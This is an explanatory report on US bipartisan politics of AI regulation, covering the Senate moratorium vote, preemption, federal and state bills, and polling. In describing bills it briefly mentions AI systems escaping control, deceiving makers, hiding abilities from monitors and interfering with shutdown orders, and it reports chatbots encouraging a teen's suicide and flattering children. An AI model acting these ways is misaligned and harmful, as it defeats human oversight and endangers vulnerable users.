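# Can bipartisan support for AI guardrails last without a serious AI harm?

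## What is the bipartisan coalition for AI guardrails?

A loose alliance of Republicans and Democrats in the United States wants binding rules on how companies build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. Politicians call such rules guardrails. Here the word covers only rules with the force of law, not AI companies' voluntary promises. The coalition has no leader and no agreed program. It includes voters who tell pollsters they want rules, lawmakers who sponsor bills across party lines, and advocacy groups that agree on little else. Its best-known victory came in July 2025, when the Senate rejected a proposal to suspend state AI laws for ten years. By June 2026 it had not persuaded Congress to pass a safety law for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

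Many American laws on dangerous technology came only after a disaster, and AI has not yet caused one on that scale. Who belongs to the coalition and what each member wants will partly determine whether it can stay together without such a disaster and turn its support into law.

### Members and motives

The coalition's least expected members are on the populist right. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split inside President Donald Trump's movement. Technology investors and executives such as Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk want few restrictions on the industry, but nationalists such as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, do not trust it with that freedom. The two groups had already fought over visas for foreign tech workers. In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri has been the populists'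 most active voice on AI.

Religious conservatives have their own reasons for wanting guardrails. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that people on the right are worried about "man's place in the cosmos." Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, considers it blasphemy to try to build something greater than the human mind. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for much less. They wanted AI to speed up, but responsibly.

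For many state politicians, the main concern is protecting children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher and school counselor, fought the moratorium because it would have undone a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. The Texas legislature meets every two years, so it could not have responded until 2027. In September 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress about their son Adam, who took his own life at 16. Matthew Raine told senators that a chatbot had encouraged Adam and offered to write a suicide note for him.

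Governors and attorneys general of both parties also want to keep their powers. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, and 16 other governors signed a letter that endorsed Trump's aim of American "AI dominance" but refused to give up the states' power to protect their citizens. Union leaders joined the coalition too, and fear of job losses extends well beyond the unions. Most Democrats come to the issue through consumer protection. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, defended state laws against robocalls and deepfakes in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

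The coalition also includes people who fear catastrophe, such as AI escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. They have not always got on with the other members. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) described a feud between "doomers," who worry about future disasters, and "ethicists," who worry about surveillance, bad working conditions and other harms that AI already does. Each camp thought the other was a distraction, and lobbyists benefited. Arnold and Toner proposed that both camps back measures each could want for its own reasons, including outside audits, a public record of AI incidents, and duties to disclose test results. Versions of all three appeared in federal bills two years later.

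The coalition's members agree more on policies than on the reasons for them. This makes the coalition broad, but some members could leave once they get the policies they want. For example, a law on chatbots for children would satisfy many of Paxton's allies but do nothing about frontier models.

### The case against guardrails

The opponents include most of the largest technology companies, much of Silicon Valley's investment industry and, for most of this period, the White House. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and listed the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks among its backers. Woolf reports that in August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million to two political funds that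 would campaign against AI-skeptic politicians.

Opponents argue that rules slow innovation and hurt small firms most, because those firms can least afford lawyers. Even Representative Scott Franklin of Florida, a Republican who co-sponsors one of the bills described below, warns against burying startups in federal red tape. Opponents also cite competition with China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a halt to AI development would mean "we will lose our edge to China," as Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This argument is stronger against a general halt than against testing or reporting duties, and none of the three main cross-party bills would impose a general halt.

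Another complaint is that a company releases one model to the whole country, so it would have to satisfy fifty sets of rules if each state wrote its own. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, replies that this patchwork has not appeared, because Illinois built on the laws of California and New York and the three together act as a national standard. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI and discloses his stake in the matter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a more neutral comparison, supports his main point, finding that the three states' safety laws share most of their definitions and duties. The details differ, however, with California giving developers 15 days to report a safety incident and New York and Illinois giving them 72 hours. For frontier models, then, the patchwork is real but small. It is probably larger for chatbots and for AI in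 hiring, where state laws vary more.

The most important objection here is that AI has not done enough damage to justify new law. Arnold and Toner quote a technology executive who wanted regulators to wait "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening." This is partly reasonable, because lawmakers who write rules before anyone has seen the harm may guard against the wrong thing. It is also the only one of the four arguments that a disaster would directly undercut, since someone who opposes guardrails because of China, for example, could still oppose them afterward.

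### How the Senate voted 99 to 1

The fight over the moratorium began with a budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The version the House passed in May 2025 included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Greene later said she had not known about the ban when she voted for the bill.

Whether by design or by luck, the clause's backers gained an advantage by putting it in a budget bill. Opponents of an ordinary Senate bill can filibuster it, which means prolonging debate to hold off a final vote, and ending the debate takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Neither party has had 60 seats for years. Certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority through a process called reconciliation. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so on paper they could pass the moratorium without any Democratic votes.

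The moratorium's Republican backers could not keep their party together. Some Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and some feared that the clause put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin rebelled. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee and had championed the moratorium, tried to save it by bargaining with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who objected that it would weaken state laws on children's safety and privacy. Their compromise cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that the ban would have applied to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal money for AI infrastructure.

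Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and the deal fell apart within a day or so. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that by about 1 a.m. on July 1 everyone could see "the votes weren't there." Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment to strike the clause. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at around 4:30 a.m., according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against it.

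The 99-1 vote overstates the coalition's support. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out, but he had not changed his mind about it. Once the moratorium was lost, its supporters had little to gain from going on record for it. An amendment of this kind needs only a simple majority, so four Republicans voting with the 47 senators on the Democratic side would have been enough to pass it.

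The 99 senators voted to leave the states alone, not to adopt guardrails, and a senator who wanted no federal AI rules could consistently vote that way. Still, the vote is evidence on whether support needs a disaster. Republicans broke with the White House's technology advisers and the richest companies in the country without an AI catastrophe pushing them to. Beall could not remember the industry suffering a similar defeat in recent years.

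### The dispute over preemption

The moratorium was one form of preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. The push for preemption continued after the vote. In November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, and in December he issued an executive order meant to create a "minimally burdensome" national policy. But an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's statute. Jung (2026) concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding the states will take a bargain between the parties, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

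The Senate's 60-vote rule gives each party a veto over ordinary bills, so Republicans cannot preempt state laws and Democrats cannot pass guardrails without votes from the other party. The obvious trade is a federal safety law in return for preemption.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that trade into their draft Great American AI Act, released on June 4, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and appeared days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) presents the draft as a way to "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, states would have lost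 the power to regulate specifically the development of AI models for three years, but kept their power over how people sell and use AI. That ban is far narrower than the one the Senate rejected, though the Future of Privacy Forum doubts that courts could always separate development from use. For example, a chatbot law that forces a company to retrain its model regulates both.

The sponsors gained another argument that same month, when the federal government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, its most capable public model, a few days after launch. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in the Washington Examiner (*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution*, 2026) that the country had no neutral way to settle who was right. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute,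 objected that officials had improvised, with doubtful legal authority and no due process for the company. On this view, a statute would protect developers as well as the public, which gives some in the industry a reason to support guardrails.

Few organized groups liked the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor. Many safety advocates wanted the federal duties without the preemption of state laws, and Knapp, writing in August, counted more than 250 state lawmakers who had recently publicly opposed it. The sponsors may need preemption to win Republican votes, but it is also the clause most likely to lose Democratic ones.

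### What three cross-party bills would do

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Energy Department run classified tests on the largest AI systems. The testers would look for signs that a system might escape control, deceive its makers, help a foreign enemy build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model itself. They could not release a system otherwise, but because the bill sets no pass mark, they could still release one that did badly. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025),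 from Hawley's office, ties the bill to national security, civil liberties and workers, concerns that span much of the coalition.

Obernolte and Trahan rely on publication and outside inspection. On July 23, 2026, they introduced the safety part of their draft in the U.S. Congress as a separate bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists as H.R. 9925. As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to publish and follow a framework, a written account of how it measures and limits catastrophic risks. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed it. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework was good enough, with a report at least every six months. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers would report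 safety incidents within 72 hours.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on that ground by any other route. That clause will appeal to developers after the Fable 5 affair.

The July bill also replaced the three-year limit on the states with a ban that has no end date but covers fewer subjects, although Roll Call still reported the limit in September. States could not place new duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, enforce consumer law and set rules for their own use of AI. Because the ban covers only "new" duties, people could dispute whether California's existing law would stand.

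In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to stop an AI system running, cut off its users or shut it down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means after an incident. An incident could be an unintended act by the system that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million of damage. It could also be something that hurt no one, such as a system hiding its abilities from monitors or interfering with an order to shut it down. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

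| | Hawley–Blumenthal | Obernolte–Trahan | Lieu–Moran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Energy | Commerce | Homeland Security |
| Who must comply | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a system | Developers above the same line, with heavier duties at $1 billion and $10 billion of AI spending over three years, if revenue is also high | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems with computing costs above $100 million |
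| Fines | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| State AI safety laws | Left alone | Partly preempted | Left alone |

### Serious harm, and three tests of survival

A serious harm means an event traced to AI that kills or injures dozens of people or more, or causes about $1 billion or more in damage. California's frontier model law, SB 53, uses similar thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as the chance that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. It also excludes harm from information a model gave if anyone could have found it elsewhere, which suggests that tracing harm to AI may be hard.

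Adam Raine's death moved senators of both parties, but it falls below the threshold for serious harm. A hundred such deaths spread over several years would also fall below it, because no single event would connect them, and so would a slow loss of jobs. An incident that shows a danger is real but does little lasting damage counts as a near miss. The coalition could therefore draw much of its strength from visible suffering without any serious harm taking place.

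To say that the coalition has lasted, one would want to see three things:

- Majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters go on wanting guardrails. A national majority is too weak a test, since nearly all Democrats and a minority of Republicans could supply one between them.
- Lawmakers from both parties sponsor guardrails and also vote for them. Sponsorship alone is cheap. Arnold and Toner suspected in 2024 that members of Congress were keener to look active on AI than to legislate, after dozens of bills had gone nowhere.
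- Binding rules pass into law and stay there. State laws count, and so do narrow federal ones such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets sexual deepfakes made without consent. Voluntary reviews of frontier models do not count, and a federal law that swept away SB 53 and put something weaker in its place would count as a loss.

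## Which AI laws followed visible harm, and which passed without it?

Since the start of 2025, American legislatures have passed two groups of AI laws without a serious AI harm. The first group followed injuries to particular people, most of them teenagers whose names came up repeatedly in the debates, and those few victims were enough to get laws passed. The second group addresses catastrophes that have not happened, and three states have passed laws of this kind for frontier models without any victims.

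### Deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

On October 2, 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, woke to frantic texts from a friend. Someone had used AI to edit innocent photos of Berry and two friends to make the girls appear nude. Within a day, edited photos of nine girls were going around their high school, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). CBS News reports that a classmate had made the images of Berry with an app, and that Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, appealed to Snapchat without success.

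Berry and McAdams began campaigning for a federal law. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill and led it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, and the House followed by 409 votes to 2, with two Republicans opposed. Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, nineteen and a half months after the morning in Aledo. The White House's *ICYMI* (2025) describes the act as a key initiative of Melania Trump, the First Lady, and quotes Cruz praising Berry and other victims by name. TIME likewise traces the law to the victims' activism.

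According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*, the act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated images. Social media companies and similar websites must remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The act places no new duty on the companies that build image generators, which may partly explain why so few lawmakers objected.

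Cruz's record suggests that a vote for the law did not necessarily mean support for AI guardrails in general. He had sided with a particular group of victims, but six weeks after the signing he was bargaining in the Senate to stop states from regulating AI.

### Chatbot deaths and the state laws

SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots (AI systems that simulate an ongoing relationship with the user), is harder to tie to one case. Two Democratic state senators, Steve Padilla and Josh Becker, introduced the bill in January 2025, three months before Adam Raine died, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2025). Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had already taken his own life in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother had sued the company. Raine's death then drew more attention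 to the bill, as did internal Meta documents that reportedly showed its chatbot having "romantic" conversations with children. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, about six months after Raine's death and twenty months after Setzer's.

All seven sponsors of California's SB 243 were Democrats. The final votes were 33 to 3 in the state Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Democrats held 30 of the 40 Senate seats, so at least three Republicans must have voted yes. The Assembly count doesn't show whether any Republicans voted yes, because 20 members did not vote and Democrats could have supplied all 59 votes.

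SB 243 requires companies to monitor chats for signs of suicidal thoughts and take steps to keep users from harming themselves, CalMatters (2025) reports. Child advocates wanted stronger protections and preferred AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the company could foresee the chatbot encouraging self-harm or violence, or having sexual conversations with them. The state Senate narrowed the bill to the worst behavior, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), but Newsom still vetoed it. Technology companies and their allies had spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against California's AI bills, according to an advocacy group's figure in Fortune (2025).

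California adopted the stricter approach a year later. On September 10, 2026, seventeen months after Raine's death, Newsom signed SB 1119, which is named after Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes time limits for minors, built-in mental health resources and a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. OpenAI, whose chatbot Raine had used, supported the bill.

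Other states had passed chatbot laws by then. Oregon and Washington, both under Democratic control, passed theirs in March 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). By the middle of the year, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws, including Republican-governed Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. All twelve require companies to have a plan for responding to suicidal users, usually by referring them to a crisis line. Georgia and Iowa went further than California's SB 243 in one respect, by requiring companies to remind adults as well as children every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

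New York went further again on October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat in the middle of a reelection campaign, signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for minors. Under the law, a chatbot may not tell a child that it is a real person, flatter the child or encourage secrecy. The state attorney general can sue for damages or ask a court to shut the chatbot down. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which could make the law hard to enforce (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

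### How SB 53 replaced SB 1047

The first serious attempt at a law against AI catastrophes failed. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. It would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power and on outside auditors. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, experts judge that even many European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

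Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to the California Governor's Office (2024), he objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its system in a high-risk setting, and that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Neither objection was based on the absence of an AI disaster.

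Newsom then commissioned advice from a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, emphasized transparency. Wiener rebuilt his bill around transparency and dropped the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including its liability provisions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed the new version, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

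SB 53 applies in full to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) see these duties mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

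Even this lighter bill lost provisions before it passed. Wiener added mandatory outside audits in July 2025, but the final text two months later did not include them. Lawmakers also dropped a procedure for extending the law to smaller developers, a provision that might have met one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

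### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, are both Democrats. As passed, the bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Early versions also included outside audits and whistleblower protections.

Hochul held the bill for months and then proposed to replace it with text that was "nearly verbatim" SB 53, City & State (2025) reports. Lawmakers refused at first but eventually won some concessions, including a new state office to receive developers' reports, according to Hochul's approval memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend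 it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The ban on risky releases, the audits and the whistleblower protections were gone, and the fines were lower. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as close to SB 53 in many respects.

The state Senate passed the amendments by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Democrats held at most 41 seats, so at least 17 Republicans voted in favor. The vote is not strong evidence of cross-party support for guardrails, because the amendments weakened an existing law, the RAISE Act, and a Republican who disliked that law had good reason to vote yes.

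Illinois's SB 315 is better evidence because it creates new duties rather than softening old ones. MeriTalk reports that it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Democrats held 78 House seats and 40 Senate seats, so at least 32 of the 40 House Republicans and 12 of the 19 Senate Republicans voted for it. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on July 6, 2026.

The Illinois law also requires an annual outside audit of whether a developer has followed its own framework, a provision that California and New York had removed. Technology companies lobbied hard against the bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Lawmakers amended the bill to meet concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others, the Daily Herald reports. The changes clarified who could act as an auditor,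 protected companies' confidential information and stated that private citizens could not sue.

### The main laws compared

| Law | Prompting harm | Votes and parties | Strength of duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (federal, 2025) | Deepfake nudes of teenagers | House 409–2, both noes Republican; Senate unanimous; Republican president | Strong but narrow: remove images within 48 hours | Prison for people who publish the images |
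| California SB 243 (2025) | Deaths of young chatbot users | Senate 33–3, with at least 3 Republicans in favor; Assembly 59–1; Democratic governor | Moderate: monitor for suicidal talk and respond | Injured users can sue |
| California SB 1119 (2026) | Adam Raine's death | Democratic author and governor | Strong: time limits for minors, alerts to parents | Legal liability for failing to act |
| California SB 53 (2025) | None | Democratic author and governor | Light: publish a safety framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
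| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025, amended 2026) | None | Amendments passed Senate 58–1, with at least 17 Republicans in favor; Democratic governor | Light: much the same as SB 53, with faster reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | None | House 110–0 and Senate 52–5, with at least 32 and 12 Republicans in favor; Democratic governor | Moderate: similar duties plus a yearly outside audit | Up to $3 million per violation |

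### Does harm decide whether a law passes?

Three states have passed laws against AI catastrophes without having suffered one, so harm is not necessary for a law to pass, and two vetoes show that it is not sufficient either. AB 1064 reached Newsom's desk within months of Raine's death, and he vetoed it. In June 2026 Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a chatbot bill passed by a Republican legislature. Having visible victims didn't make passage especially quick either. The Take It Down Act took nineteen and a half months from the case that prompted it, while Wiener got SB 53 signed twelve months after Newsom rejected its predecessor.

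The evidence better supports a weaker version of this reading, that harm helps determine how strong a law can be. CSIS found that the strictest proposals for regulating frontier models failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies were already doing became law. Chatbot laws, by contrast, became stricter. California moved from monitoring and reminders in 2025 to time limits and parental alerts in 2026, and New York then banned whole categories of behavior.

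However, the difference might have little to do with victims. A time limit for children costs a company less than a ban on releasing its best model, so the company has less reason to fight it. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 fits that explanation. So does the Illinois audit, which shows that frontier laws can also get stronger without a disaster. But Illinois lawmakers acted amid some alarm about AI. In April 2026 Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and this had alarmed even the White House.

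### Does harm decide how widely the parties share it?

The second reading fits the record better, at least on which states act. Republican-led states passed chatbot laws, but Democrats controlled all three states that had frontier laws when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed them in October 2026. Even so, compulsory transparency has some support on the right. AEI is a free-market research institute, and its report calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point."

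Party differences in AI lawmaking go beyond frontier models. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) compared 385 state bills from before November 2025 to find which combinations of conditions went with high or low activity. States with Democratic-leaning voters and young populations introduced many AI bills, as did rich states with Democratic governors. States with Republican-leaning voters tended to introduce few, whatever their other characteristics. Bills in the category that included chatbots were scarce across much of the Republican heartland, and the researchers thought conservative states gave them low priority.

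Within months, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed chatbot laws. The study counted introduced bills, whether or not they passed, and did not test the effect of harm. Still, the chatbot laws did not fit the pattern it found, and MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes them advancing in both Republican and Democratic states. The deaths of young users are an obvious possible explanation for the change.

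Utah comes closest to a direct test, because a Republican legislature considered both types of rule in the same session. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google executive, introduced HB 286 in early 2026. It would have required frontier developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting children, disclose risk assessments, and report safety incidents, according to Deseret News (2026). PYMNTS reports that the bill capped penalties at $1 million and cleared its committee unanimously.

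In a one-sentence memo to Utah's Republican leaders on February 12, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable," without further explanation (*Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the memo as a sign that the administration was starting to intervene directly in the states. On the House floor, Fiefia told of a teenager named Adam who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. "This was preventable," he said. The House majority leader, also a Republican, then moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Other bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced in the same session, News From The States reports.

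Fiefia could point to a victim, and his bill covered children, but he didn't have the White House's approval. His defeat suggests that the subject of a law and the attitude of party leaders can matter more than whether anyone has been hurt. Both factors favored the Take It Down Act, which the First Lady supported. In 2026, the administration's opposition and the absence of victims both worked against frontier AI laws, and too few laws have passed so far to separate the two effects.

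Texas passed the Responsible AI Governance Act in June 2025, though no single death prompted it. *Gov. Abbott signs Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) into law* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive AI law in a Republican-led state. The act bans building AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, but it is only a loose exception because it does not require frontier developers to plan for catastrophes. In Michigan, Republican state representative Sarah Lightner has sponsored a frontier AI bill that would require audits, but by mid-2026 it was not close to passing.

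Most Republican legislators in Illinois supported a frontier AI law that no disaster had prompted, after Democrats brought it forward and changed parts of it to meet their concerns. As the minority, they could not have stopped the bill, so they gave up little by voting yes. Still, they could have voted no, as five senators did. Harm may therefore have less effect on whether Republican lawmakers accept guardrails than on whether Republican leaders spend time on them, and perhaps defy the White House to do so.

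## How far do Republicans and Democrats agree about AI risk?

Republican and Democratic voters share many worries about AI, and in most polls majorities of both want more regulation. They disagree about whether to trust the government to regulate AI, and about some possible rules. In polls from late 2025 to July 2026, the partisan gap (the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer) ranges from zero to 65 percentage points, depending on the question.

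Part of the reason is that polls on AI measure four different things: worry about the technology, a wish for more regulation, trust in the government to regulate well, and a preference for one remedy over another. A person can have one without the others, such as someone who fears chatbots but expects federal regulation to make things worse. With one exception, which is noted, the polls below ended before July 21, 2026, so they give a baseline for judging how that month's AI security incidents affected opinion.

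### Worry

Since 2021, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

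The parties reached that point from opposite directions. The share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then kept rising, while the Republican share fell from 59% in 2023. These shifts don't show in the national figure, which has barely changed since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* puts it at 52% both that year and in June 2026.

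Two parties can have equal shares of worried people and still differ in how strongly those people worry. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults conducted on March 19–23, 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were somewhat concerned raises the figures to 89% and 78% and narrows the gap to 11 points. Democrats may always have felt more strongly in a way Pew's question could not detect, or the parties may have moved apart in the nine months between the polls.

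How far the parties agree also depends on the risk. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania on what people expected AI to do to several areas of life over the next ten years. On children's safety online, 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expected harm, and on personal privacy 74% and 65% did. The gap was wider on jobs (66% to 50%) and wider still on the environment (58% to 37%). Republican and Democratic state legislatures have both passed laws on child safety. The poll cannot show that voters' agreement caused those laws, but a Republican legislator who backs a chatbot bill is at least not going against the party's voters.

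People can like AI and still want rules for it. In a Fox News poll of April 2026, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavorably. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 83% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. The 43% is a rough estimate because that group had only 84 people.

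### The two Annenberg surveys of 2026

Annenberg offers the best evidence on whether support for regulation in each party was changing before late July, because it asked mostly the same people the same question twice in one year. It interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, and 1,241 took part both times. Each time it asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It also asked whether people would support or oppose new data centers in their area.

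| Answer | Democrats, Feb–Mar | Democrats, Jun–Jul | Republicans, Feb–Mar | Republicans, Jun–Jul | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% | 24, then 22 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% | 7, then 5 |
| Oppose new data centers nearby | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% | 18, then 15 |

The partisan gap on regulation shrank from 24 points to 22, and Republicans moved further than Democrats. The samples are too small to show that Republicans are moving toward the Democrats' view.

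Pollsters weight their samples to match the national population, which makes the results less precise than the number of interviews suggests. The loss is called the design effect. Annenberg put it at 1.67 for the summer survey, so its 643 Democrats carry about as much information as 385 people picked purely at random (643 ÷ 1.67), and its 515 Republicans about as much as 308. The usual 95% margin of error for a group of *n* people is

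1.96 × √(1.67 × 0.25 ÷ *n*)

where 0.25 stands for an evenly split answer, the case with the widest margin. That gives about 5.0 points either way for Democrats and 5.6 for Republicans. The spring figures are nearly the same.

The margin of error for a gap between two groups combines the margins for both groups: √(5.0² + 5.6²), or about 7.5 points. The summer gap of 22 points could therefore be anywhere from about 15 to about 30. A change in the gap between two surveys has a larger margin, about 10.6 points, because the gap in each survey has its own error. Annenberg measured a change of 2 points, which is within that margin.

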